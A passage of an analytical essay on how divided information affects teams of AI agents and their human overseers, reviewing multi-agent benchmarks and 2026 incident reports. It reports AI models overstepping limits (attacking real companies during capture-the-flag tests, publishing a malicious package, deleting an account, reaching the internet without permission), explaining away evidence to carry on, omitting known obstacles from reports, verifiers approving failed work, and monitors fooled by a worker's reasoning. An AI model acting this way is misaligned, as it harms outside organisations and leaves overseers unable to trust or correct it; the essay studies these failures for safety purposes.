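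Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy on the three original tasks from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, but even then over half of the answers were wrong. The standard prompt may have contributed by telling agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent in the evacuation task had eight facts to choose from, and the limit may have encouraged agents to repeat what everyone already agreed on.

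Appointing a dissenter raised accuracy with one model and lowered it with another. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others, accuracy rose to 49.2%. The same change cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%, apparently because the dissenter disrupted agents that had been cooperating well.

The structured protocol in the table worked much better. For two rounds, each agent states one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and votes. The protocol doesn't reveal that the agents have different information or require them to disclose everything. A third model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, went from 4.3% to 74.3%.

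These gains are impressive for such a simple change, but they may be smaller on other tasks. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion on the full benchmark and only 17.3% on these 18 tasks, so the baseline here was unusually low. The protocol also suits these tasks because it prompts every agent for a reason against the leading answer, and the private facts exist to rule out the tempting wrong answer. The reader in the invoice example would need a different question, because it has no information that anyone is considering a payment.

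### Agents that exchange data and still get the wrong answer

In a hidden profile, the agents don't know that any information is missing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed that difficulty in *SILO-BENCH* by splitting the input of a computing problem equally among the agents and telling each one what the group had to compute. Every agent therefore had good reason to contact the others.

The 30 tasks fall into three levels of difficulty. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number in a divided list, each agent can compute its own result and send it to a collector. In the middle tasks, such as computing running totals, each agent mainly needs something from its neighbor. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other. Liu and colleagues ran every task with teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, using three open-weight models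 and three ways of communicating, for a total of 1,620 experiments.

The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. DeepSeek's average fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100, and from 62.0% on the easiest level to 11.7% on the hardest.

All agents in a team were copies of one model, so jargon could not divide them as it had divided NASA's offices. But sharing a model did not make the teams reliable when each copy had received different messages. In one run, 100 copies had to compute a single checksum and submitted 12 different answers, with 86 copies agreeing on one.

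Success fell with team size partly because bigger teams had more data to process. When Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single copy of GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate on the easiest tasks fell from 96.7% with two agents' worth of data to 20.0% with 100 agents' worth. But teams did worse than the single copy at every size. On the hardest tasks, a pair of agents succeeded 41.0% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a single agent with the same data. With 50 agents' worth of data, the single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time and the team never did.

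The researchers conclude that agents communicate competently but fail to combine what they receive. In 28.6% of the runs whose failures they classified, the logs confirmed that an agent had all the data and still answered wrong, as when one submitted 619 instead of 620. But it was more common for an agent to answer before it had gathered the data it needed to combine, which happened in 37.2% of runs. (A run could have several kinds of failure.) In one of these, an agent submitted 208 after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents, and the right answer was 114.

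The HiddenBench and Silo-Bench results therefore seem to differ on where pooling breaks down, probably mostly because the tasks differ. In the evacuation task, four sentences about a bridge and a tunnel are easy to combine once someone has stated them, whereas sorting numbers from 50 agents requires exact bookkeeping, and a single error ruins the result. Structural secrecy is usually more like the evacuation task, because the hard part is realizing that somebody else has a fact worth asking for. But a company that solved that problem by forwarding everything to one agent could run into the bookkeeping problem instead.

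### Barriers that the agents cannot cross

Agents in these two benchmarks could tell each other anything. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real compartment by enforcing the division with operating-system permissions. The Planner reads the full requirements of a software task but cannot change any files. The Executor changes the files and runs commands but receives only a brief. The Verifier reads the requirements and the evidence of what the Executor did, then approves or rejects the result.

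Much of the detail seems to be lost before it reaches the Executor. In 792 runs, the Planner's channel contained 79% of the critical terms from the requirements on average, and the Executor's commands and their output contained 24%. The 24% is a lower bound on what reached the Executor, since an Executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording.

Even so, the division had little effect on the average score. With Gemini-3 Flash in every role, the full team scored half a percentage point higher than a single agent with full access, a difference that could be due to chance. The team did better by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent did worst, and worse by 7 to 10 points on the easier three fifths. Some of that pattern may be an artifact, because tasks on which the single agent was merely unlucky would also count as hard, and scores on them would tend to rise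 on a second try. Enforcing the roles instead of only describing them in a prompt made no significant difference to the pass rate, but it cut the Verifier's attempts to rewrite the Executor's code from 256 to 72.

In TeamBench, Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed an automatic grader, or 22.3% if missing verdicts are counted as refusals. The Verifiers could read both the rule and the evidence that someone had broken it, but some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the Executor's statement that the work was complete. Removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. This part of the study used small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and a stronger checker might do better. Still, the result is a reason not to blame every missed problem on an information barrier.

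Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes the opposite case, in which an agent reasons well but lacks the information it needs. Heng proves that an agent can guarantee an acceptable action only if some action is acceptable in every situation consistent with what the agent has been told. If k situations look identical and each requires a different action, the best strategy succeeds one time in k.

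Heng had teams make, cancel and restore changes to a shared setting, then asked a current model which change was in force. When the model could see the last event, it was right in all 40 tasks. When that event was hidden, three different histories looked the same to the model, and it was right in 12 to 17 of 40 tasks, close to the 13 expected from guessing. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes did not significantly improve the score. Adding one sentence that stated the hidden event brought it back to 40.

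The theorem also suggests that an agent can get around some barriers if it has an option that is acceptable in every case its information fits. The payer's four fields fit both an honest change of bank and a fraud, but paying is right only if the change is honest. Holding the payment until an employee has phoned the supplier is acceptable in both cases. A payer with that option could act safely without reading the email, although this would cause some delay.

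Another of Heng's experiments used a TeamBench task in which the whole team shared a limit of 20 commands. Each agent had sensible reasons for its own commands, but the team exceeded the limit in all five runs. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded it in four of five. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, the team stayed within the limit every time. Five runs are very few, but the result fits Vaughan's account of the foam strikes, because even when every agent could see the total, none was responsible for acting on it.

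Heng also found errors that checks between pairs of agents can't detect. Agents with separate views had to match entries across several catalogs. Each match can look reasonable even when a chain of matches implies that two different entries in the same catalog are the same item. This happened in 9 of 40 merges. Checks that compared two catalogs at a time never caught it, but a check across the whole network caught all nine.

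### Deciding what each agent needs to know

In many systems, an AI model also creates the compartments. A lead agent splits a job into parts, starts a subagent for each, and writes the subagent's instructions. The subagent has only the information in those instructions and whatever it finds afterwards, so the lead agent is restricting information on a need-to-know basis, whether or not anyone intended this as a security measure.

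*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models give each subagent exactly the information it needs. Each of the 110 scenarios lists two to six subagent roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and seven to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model divides the information once by listing the pieces for each role and once by writing the actual instructions. One piece in each scenario is a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the lead agent but is of no use to any subagent.

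The 33 commercial models got everything right in 17.2% of attempts on average. GPT-5.5 was far ahead at 62.0%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 31.4%. Newer models were not always better, as two versions of OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 scored 42.7% and 35.7%.

An attempt fails if the model makes a single mistake, whether it gives a role information the role shouldn't have or withholds information the role needs. On average, a model gave roles about two pieces of information per scenario that they weren't supposed to have. This matters for security and can encourage cheating, as when a coder receives the private tests that a reviewer will use to judge the code. Omissions are more relevant to structural secrecy, because oversharing hides nothing and an extra fact might occasionally help an agent notice a problem. Models often left out background that several roles needed. Depending on how the roles were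 arranged, they withheld it from reviewers 17% to 45% of the time and from the agents doing the work 12% to 39% of the time. A reviewer without this background has instructions that look complete but lack what it needs to judge the work.

Sun and colleagues wrote the answer key and scored only the instructions, without running any subagents. A capable subagent might find the missing background in its files or ask for it. Results from working systems suggest that imperfect delegation is often good enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's figures for a team in which Claude Fable 5 planned the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents carried it out. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the team achieved 96% of Fable 5's own performance at 46% of the cost.

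Web search suits teams of agents because the parts of a search seldom depend on each other. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* describes an earlier research system from Anthropic, in which a lead agent and its subagents beat a single agent by more than 90% in the company's internal tests. The developers found that subagents duplicated each other's work when the lead agent described their tasks vaguely. They also considered the design less suitable for jobs whose steps all depend on each other, as in much programming. Joint facts arise from this kind of dependence, so good results on web searches are weak evidence that a team would notice one.

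### Obstacles left out of reports

The agent that did the work also has to report information back. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on blocker deception, the company's term for failing to disclose something that got in the way of a task. According to the summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), says this finding comes from two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. It adds that extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

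These tests involved a single agent and its report, not a team, but they matter here because a report is often all that the next agent or a human overseer receives. Suppose an agent can't open a supplier file, so it checks an invoice against last year's copy and reports that the invoice is in order. Readers of the report can't tell that the check was weaker than usual. HiddenBench's protocol would not necessarily help, since it relies on each agent to volunteer what it knows.

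OpenAI's name for the behavior implies an intention to mislead. A model that leaves out an obstacle to make its work look better is engaging in concealment, which is different from structural secrecy. If the model leaves it out because it was instructed to write a short summary of results, the omission is closer to what happened to the dissent at Thiokol. The reader is equally uninformed in both cases, but the remedies differ. Adding a field for obstacles would probably fix omissions caused by a short format, but a model concealing an obstacle might fill it in with "none".

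### Teams that wrote computer-checked proofs

Large teams of agents have nevertheless completed very difficult joint projects. In September 2026, before the faster proof by 1,000 agents, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

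These teams pooled divided information on a much larger scale than in any of the benchmarks. Two features of their work made this easier than piecing together a fact about a danger when each agent holds only part of it.

Mathematics is divided into exactly stated results, so an agent that uses another agent's theorem needs only its statement, not its proof. Unlike a risk score or a cleaned-up invoice, the statement omits nothing the next agent needs. The proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, then tests whether the agents' results fit together. If one agent proves a result for positive numbers and another applies it to all numbers, the checker rejects the second proof and reports where it fails, even if neither agent has noticed the mismatch. No comparable program can detect that an odd email and a payment don't belong together.

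The teams also had an existing proof to guide them. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* notes that the 1,000 agents were converting this proof. People had already established which results the argument needed, so an agent usually knew when one was missing.

Shared files probably helped less than they might seem to. Silo-Bench also let some teams communicate through a shared file system, but this was not the best method for any of the three models. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 31.5% of the time with shared files and 40.4% when every message went to the whole team. The proof-writing teams used much newer models, so nobody can say how much of the difference in results comes from the checker and how much from better agents.

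A second project suggests that agents can manage without a proof checker. More than 1,000 agents coordinated by Claude Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system in eight days. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* adds that they started from an empty folder, also tested and reviewed the code, and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. Tests check a program less completely than a proof checker does, but they still give a team frequent evidence of whether the program's parts work together. Companies chose to publish these demonstrations, which don't show how often similar projects fail.

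### From test tasks to real compartments

The findings about agents that fail to ask may soon be outdated. The newest models tested in HiddenBench were from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and all three models in Silo-Bench date from 2025. Gemini-2.5-Pro already recovered much of the divided information without a special protocol. Today's models are far more capable, and the proof-writing teams make it hard to believe that groups of these models would still score 30% on HiddenBench. But general ability did not reliably predict group performance on that benchmark, so someone would have to run it again with current models.

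Heng's limit will not become outdated in this way, because it concerns information that never reaches the agent. A better model in the payer's position might ask more questions, but the design gives it nobody to ask. Most agents in HiddenBench and Silo-Bench could send any message, which made the experiments easier in that respect than working inside a compartment. An agent that doesn't volunteer a fact in open conversation is unlikely to report it on a form with four fields. But a form with a field for anything unusual about the source might work better than open conversation, as the structured protocol did.

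The tasks were also harder than many safety decisions. An agent in the evacuation task had to choose one of three places, and it got no credit for saying that something seemed wrong. An agent that handles payments or deletes records can often stop and call a person, and a vague suspicion is enough reason to do so, even if the agent can't identify the danger. None of these experiments measured how often agents with part of a warning would stop and ask for help, or how many harmless tasks they would interrupt by doing so.

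## Incident reports from 2026: what the AI and its overseers did not know

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents were much less controlled than experiments, since nobody had decided in advance who would know what. But they did real harm, and the companies had kept transcripts, so investigators could check what was in each model's context when it acted. Anthropic and OpenAI have also described what the people running the tests knew.

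### An online environment described as offline

Anthropic regularly gives its models capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises in all four incidents that Anthropic has reported. In the prompt, Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was online.

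Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the open connection. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some idea of how that could happen. Some of Irregular's tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. The firm runs thousands of simulations for each new model, usually within two or three days, and now plans a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup.

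Anthropic had written the prompt and Irregular had built the environment, so recognizing that the two contradicted each other required knowing about both. Only the model had evidence of both, because it had the prompt in its context and was receiving replies from real servers. Each of the four models handled that evidence differently.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company's chat application when it found a real company with nearly the same name. Irregular normally checks that invented names aren't in use, but it missed this one. The model attacked the real company in four runs. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

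Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry where programmers download Python code. Early in the run, it wrote that this would be a real attack, and not okay, if the registry were real. It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model got into a security company's database as a result.

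An internal research model lost contact with its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then broke into an outside company's system. Much later, it recognized the name of a real company, declared that company out of bounds and stopped.

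The earliest incident, in January, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, which made the exercise impossible, and it tried to abort. The abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

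Of everything in the four incidents, these failed attempts to quit came closest to an agent raising a problem with its overseers, although the model was reacting to a broken exercise and not to the discovery that its new target was real. A working way to quit might well have helped. Anthropic later replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns of losing its target every time.

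### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic had transcripts of all these runs, but for months nobody there noticed the incidents. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of its own incident prompted Anthropic to look. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three of the incidents, the oldest from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

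Anthropic's first search also missed a set of online runs, including the January incident. Its staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

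Complete records may be an advantage AI systems have over NASA, but here they made no difference until somebody had a reason to search them. That search found most of the problem in a day. Irregular says the attacks were hard to detect partly because logs of a hacking exercise are full of hacking, so ordinary monitoring software raises alarms about nearly everything. The real attacks happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run.

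### The same fault at other companies

In a similar incident in May, Google's Gemini gained access to three companies' systems during a test conducted by Irregular, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and had stopped in all three cases. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Google learned of the incident only when Irregular told it in late July. The public heard about it in September.

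Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular. Irregular says all of these disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario. Anthropic's account differs slightly because its incidents involved several fictional scenarios in the same environment.

Models from competing developers went wrong in one contractor's tests over a period of months, and each developer had only its own transcripts. Some of the evidence did come together on the computers of the company that Opus 4.7 attacked. The model found user names left by earlier visitors, such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF is short for capture the flag). Anthropic suspects that these visitors were other AI instances. The company could have seen all these visits, but it did not know that anyone was running an exercise.

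### A false belief or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' false belief that they were offline. Anthropic had told them so, and they treated everything they reached as part of the exercise, which it called arguably reasonable. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend.

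By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its longer assessment identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed when its only evidence was what they had written.

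Whether structural secrecy accounts for the harm depends largely on which explanation is right. If the models acted on a false belief, they lacked a fact that somebody could have supplied, and supplying it would probably have prevented the harm. If Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence and explained it away, its situation was less like the payer with four fields and more like the normalization of deviance at NASA, where people had the facts but had stopped finding them alarming.

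Irregular still gives something close to the July explanation. It also argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so badly secured that most leading models could break in. The poor security is a good reason not to be impressed by the models' skill, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had itself described as real.

The September explanation is better supported, at least for Mythos 5. It rests on experiments as well as on the model's own account, and it is less flattering to Anthropic, which in July had been able to put most of the blame on a faulty setup. Anthropic also found that one of its more hopeful observations had been partly luck. In July it had pointed out that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognized a real company. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped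 within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. (Google's statement that Gemini stopped in all three cases deserves the same caution until someone repeats those runs.)

There is also a hint of concealment. Researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note that no operator would read. Anthropic considers this a small effect and found no case in which a model tried to hide evidence of what it had done.

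### Which clues changed what the models did

Unlike the Challenger teleconference, a language model's decision can be rerun, at least approximately, with one fact added. Anthropic's researchers cut a transcript off shortly before a harmful action, edited the evidence, and let the model continue from there many times, a method they call resampling. The table gives the main results for two of the models.

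| Model | Clue added to the transcript | Reruns in which the model still acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
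| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica | 0% by the original route |

Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, so more proof of that made no difference, but clues about authorization did. The model had assumed that it was allowed to attack any system that had the target's name and could be reached from the exercise. In reruns, its reasoning questioned this assumption only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes in 75% of cases. They then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems. Although these questions gave the model no new facts, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

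When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of reruns in which it noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. Only the unambiguous line stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

Mythos 5, like Opus 4.7, responded to a clear statement of what it was allowed to touch, as well as to facts, though the effect faded quickly as it continued working. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

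None of the original prompts had contained such a statement. Irregular says that the instructions did give the addresses where the model should find its target, but giving an address doesn't forbid the model from looking elsewhere. Anthropic thought in July that a clear account of which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet altogether. Leaving out the rules did not improve safety, which was also true of the planners that Kolluri and colleagues studied.

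These tests have weaknesses. An edited transcript still contains everything the model did before the cut, and that history may push the model to continue. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from the outside world. AI graders scored most of the results, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Readers without the history

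One of Anthropic's experiments is good evidence for separating instances. Researchers showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during its run, on its own, to a fresh instance of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, described it as part of a simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest.

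The comparison is slightly unfair because the fresh instances had to answer a direct question, while the original had only volunteered its thoughts. The researchers had also questioned the original directly, by interrupting its transcript. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that it might be affecting real systems. That rate had fallen to about 15% by its 250th action and close to zero by the time it published the package. The difference came from what had accumulated in the model's context, since its weights, and therefore its ability to recognize a real server, had not changed.

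The internal research model was biased in the same direction, though less strongly. While it was working out whether the internet was real, it classified 31% of the evidence as indicating that it was, compared with 66% when fresh instances classified the same evidence.

A copy of the worker with the same information adds little as a checker, but here a copy with less information did much better. A designer could reasonably conclude that a checker should judge the evidence before reading the worker's interpretation, as a second doctor might look at an X-ray before hearing the first diagnosis.

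Anthropic ran a monitor, another Claude model that reviews transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. On the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions because it too accepted the worker's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the worker's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

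The monitor caught the problem in the internal research model's run by reading the model's reasoning. The actions looked like an ordinary exercise, but the model had written a remark about the harm. A monitor without access to the reasoning would probably have missed this incident. Anthropic could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and on these figures that would have caught all three incidents, though it would also produce more alarms for someone to check.

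A reader without the history also has little chance of finding a fact that depends on combining separate pieces of information. A fresh instance can tell from one page that a website belongs to a real business, but to see that Opus 4.7 should not have been there, it would also need to know that the task's target was a fictional company.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents' runs isolated from one another, but agents shared information across runs, which considerably increased the harm. By contrast, OpenAI staff who had seen warning signs were not in touch with those who needed to know about them.

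According to OpenAI's technical report, released on August 26, an internal team observed in late May an agent passing messages through a shared software service and some internet access that OpenAI had not permitted. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation that was also using the shared service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

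The service broke down late on July 4 under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness they had found, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders of this response did not know that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and the June responders had identified it by name. By July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet, and the main intrusion at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and July 13.

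On July 16 Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alert followed on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face replied that during its own investigation it had already replaced two of those credentials and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had been investigating different parts of the same event, and they established the connection within a day of comparing their findings.

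Both forms of structural secrecy appear in this history. In July the leaders lacked a fact that colleagues had, while in June the on-call staff had the fact but did not find it alarming enough to stop the test. That judgment is easier to understand because the test was meant to find out whether models could attack computers, so everyone expected some signs of an attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the matter as a failure to notice and act on several signals. OpenAI does not say why the May observation never reached the July leaders, but it does mention that agents' behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. This is plausibly part of the reason. In July the responders were dealing with a compromised server, a familiar kind of security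 problem, and they repaired it as one. The agents' unauthorized cooperation fell under a different specialty.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a need-to-know rule kept the teams apart. The incident is therefore strong evidence that structural secrecy can arise among the people who oversee AI, but only weak evidence that deliberate compartments cause it.

It is also unclear how much the missing information would have mattered. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". If the July leaders had known about the message board, they might have kept the evaluations switched off for longer. But the on-call staff in June did know about it, and they let the evaluation continue. OpenAI had monitors that read models'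 written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It has since rewritten its rules for escalating such warnings.

The same incident is also one of the best arguments for isolation. OpenAI had meant to keep these runs separate, and the agents became more dangerous when that separation failed. Anthropic likewise believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Isolating agents doesn't require isolating the people who monitor them. Both companies needed stronger barriers around their agents and better communication among those people.

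### Few cases, mostly described by the companies involved

These incidents are few, and they are not independent. All of Anthropic's and Google's happened in one contractor's tests. Every incident, including OpenAI's, involved models that had been told to attack something and were running without the safeguards in the customer versions. A model that has spent hours trying to break into a fictional company may respond to a sign of trouble very differently from one that pays invoices.

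The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. This collection is larger, but it is biased in the same way as the accident inquiries because it includes only failures.

Reports of null results are rarer and help somewhat. METR (2026) searched its own evaluations and, in an initial scan, found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is also mostly a null result. But most of those runs probably had no open connection, and we can learn little about what an agent would do on the internet from runs where it couldn't reach it. To assess the argument about divided knowledge, it would be useful to compare similar tests in which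 one set of overseers had pooled what they knew and another had not, but nobody has done so. The resampling tests come closest, but they vary what the model knows rather than what its overseers know.

The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves. Anthropic deserves credit for changing its explanation between July and September, but the change shows how wrong a first report can be, even when its writers have the full transcripts. OpenAI has legal reasons to choose its words carefully, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed it over the incident and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

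Outsiders have checked only parts of the record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI's offices and covers the models' conduct between June 26 and July 13. It does not cover the team's observation in late May or the decisions of OpenAI's staff, so the account of who knew what at OpenAI still relies on OpenAI's own statements.

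METR is also investigating the Anthropic incidents, under an agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and allows employees to share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of November. It did release a report on Anthropic that month, but that was a separate project about the company's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

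## Trials and proposals for restoring information across barriers

A company that divides information among its agents can restore access to some of it without removing every barrier. Researchers have tested several methods on artificial tasks or replayed transcripts. Companies adopted other methods after the 2026 incidents but have published no trials of them, and some methods have only been proposed. Each method gives someone information they previously lacked, which also creates a new opportunity for an attacker or a misbehaving model.

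| Remedy | Information restored, and to whom | New exposure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller that chooses who speaks | Agents' private facts, to the whole team | Every agent reads every message | Experiments on artificial tasks |
| Plain statements of what is real and in scope | The limits of the task, to the agent doing it | Forged permissions | Replays of real incidents |
| A way to stop and report | An obstacle, to the overseer | Needless or provoked stops | Replays of one incident |
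| Underlying facts as well as scores | Evidence, to the agent or monitor that decides | Private data and hidden instructions | Experiments on artificial tasks |
| Escalation rules | One team's warning, to people who can stop the work | Wider knowledge of unfixed weaknesses | Adopted without a published trial |
| A read-only overseer | Combinations of records, to one reader | A single target that can see everything | Proposed |

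### A controller that chooses who speaks

Agents in the HiddenBench tasks usually failed because they did not mention the facts that only they had. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) added a controller that decides what the discussion needs next and which agent should provide it.

After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each possible answer. Consilience turns these reports and the transcript into six numbers, which measure uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, the length of the discussion, and whether the group has become confident too early. The controller then asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, give a relevant fact nobody has mentioned, or share its most telling facts after a long silence. It sends requests about disagreement to the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average, and requests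 for facts to the agent that has spoken least, since that agent probably has the most left to say.

Across 12 open-weight models, teams with the best controller chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 26% for teams that took turns. The best controller was also the simplest, a set of fixed thresholds. For example, it triggered a challenge when the group's confidence was high but the latest message had added little evidence. A language model in the same role scored 80%, and a small trained network scored 77%.

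The teams even beat agents that scored about 70% after receiving all the facts at once but could not discuss them. Hearing the facts one at a time, with a reason for each, may have helped these models use them. On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, teams that took turns scored 50%, agents with all the facts scored 37%, and the best controller scored 67%.

Consilience also checks the controller's choices. It tries every permitted request from the same point in the discussion and scores each result with a formula, J, in which lower is better. The regret of a request is its J minus the lowest J. Babu and colleagues collect the regrets from n earlier discussions and set a threshold at the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 19 earlier discussions and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the new discussion resembles the earlier ones, the regret of the controller's choice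 has at least a 90% chance of staying within the threshold. If the regret exceeds the threshold, Consilience makes the request with the lowest J instead.

This guarantee covers one step of a discussion at a time, and it concerns J, not whether the final answer is right. The check also seems to add little accuracy, since the fixed thresholds averaged 82% on the same models without it. The main comparison is with taking turns, although HiddenBench's simpler structured protocol had already produced large gains on some of these tasks. Nobody has shown how much a controller adds beyond those gains.

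The main drawback of Consilience for a company with compartments is that all the agents read one transcript. If the payment firm used it, the reader's remarks about the strange email would reach the payer, but so could an instruction hidden in the email. The message board that OpenAI's agents built was similar, and some of them adopted goals they found there. Consilience also needs a question with a list of possible answers, and nobody at the payment firm has asked whether the email is genuine.

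### What is real and what is in scope

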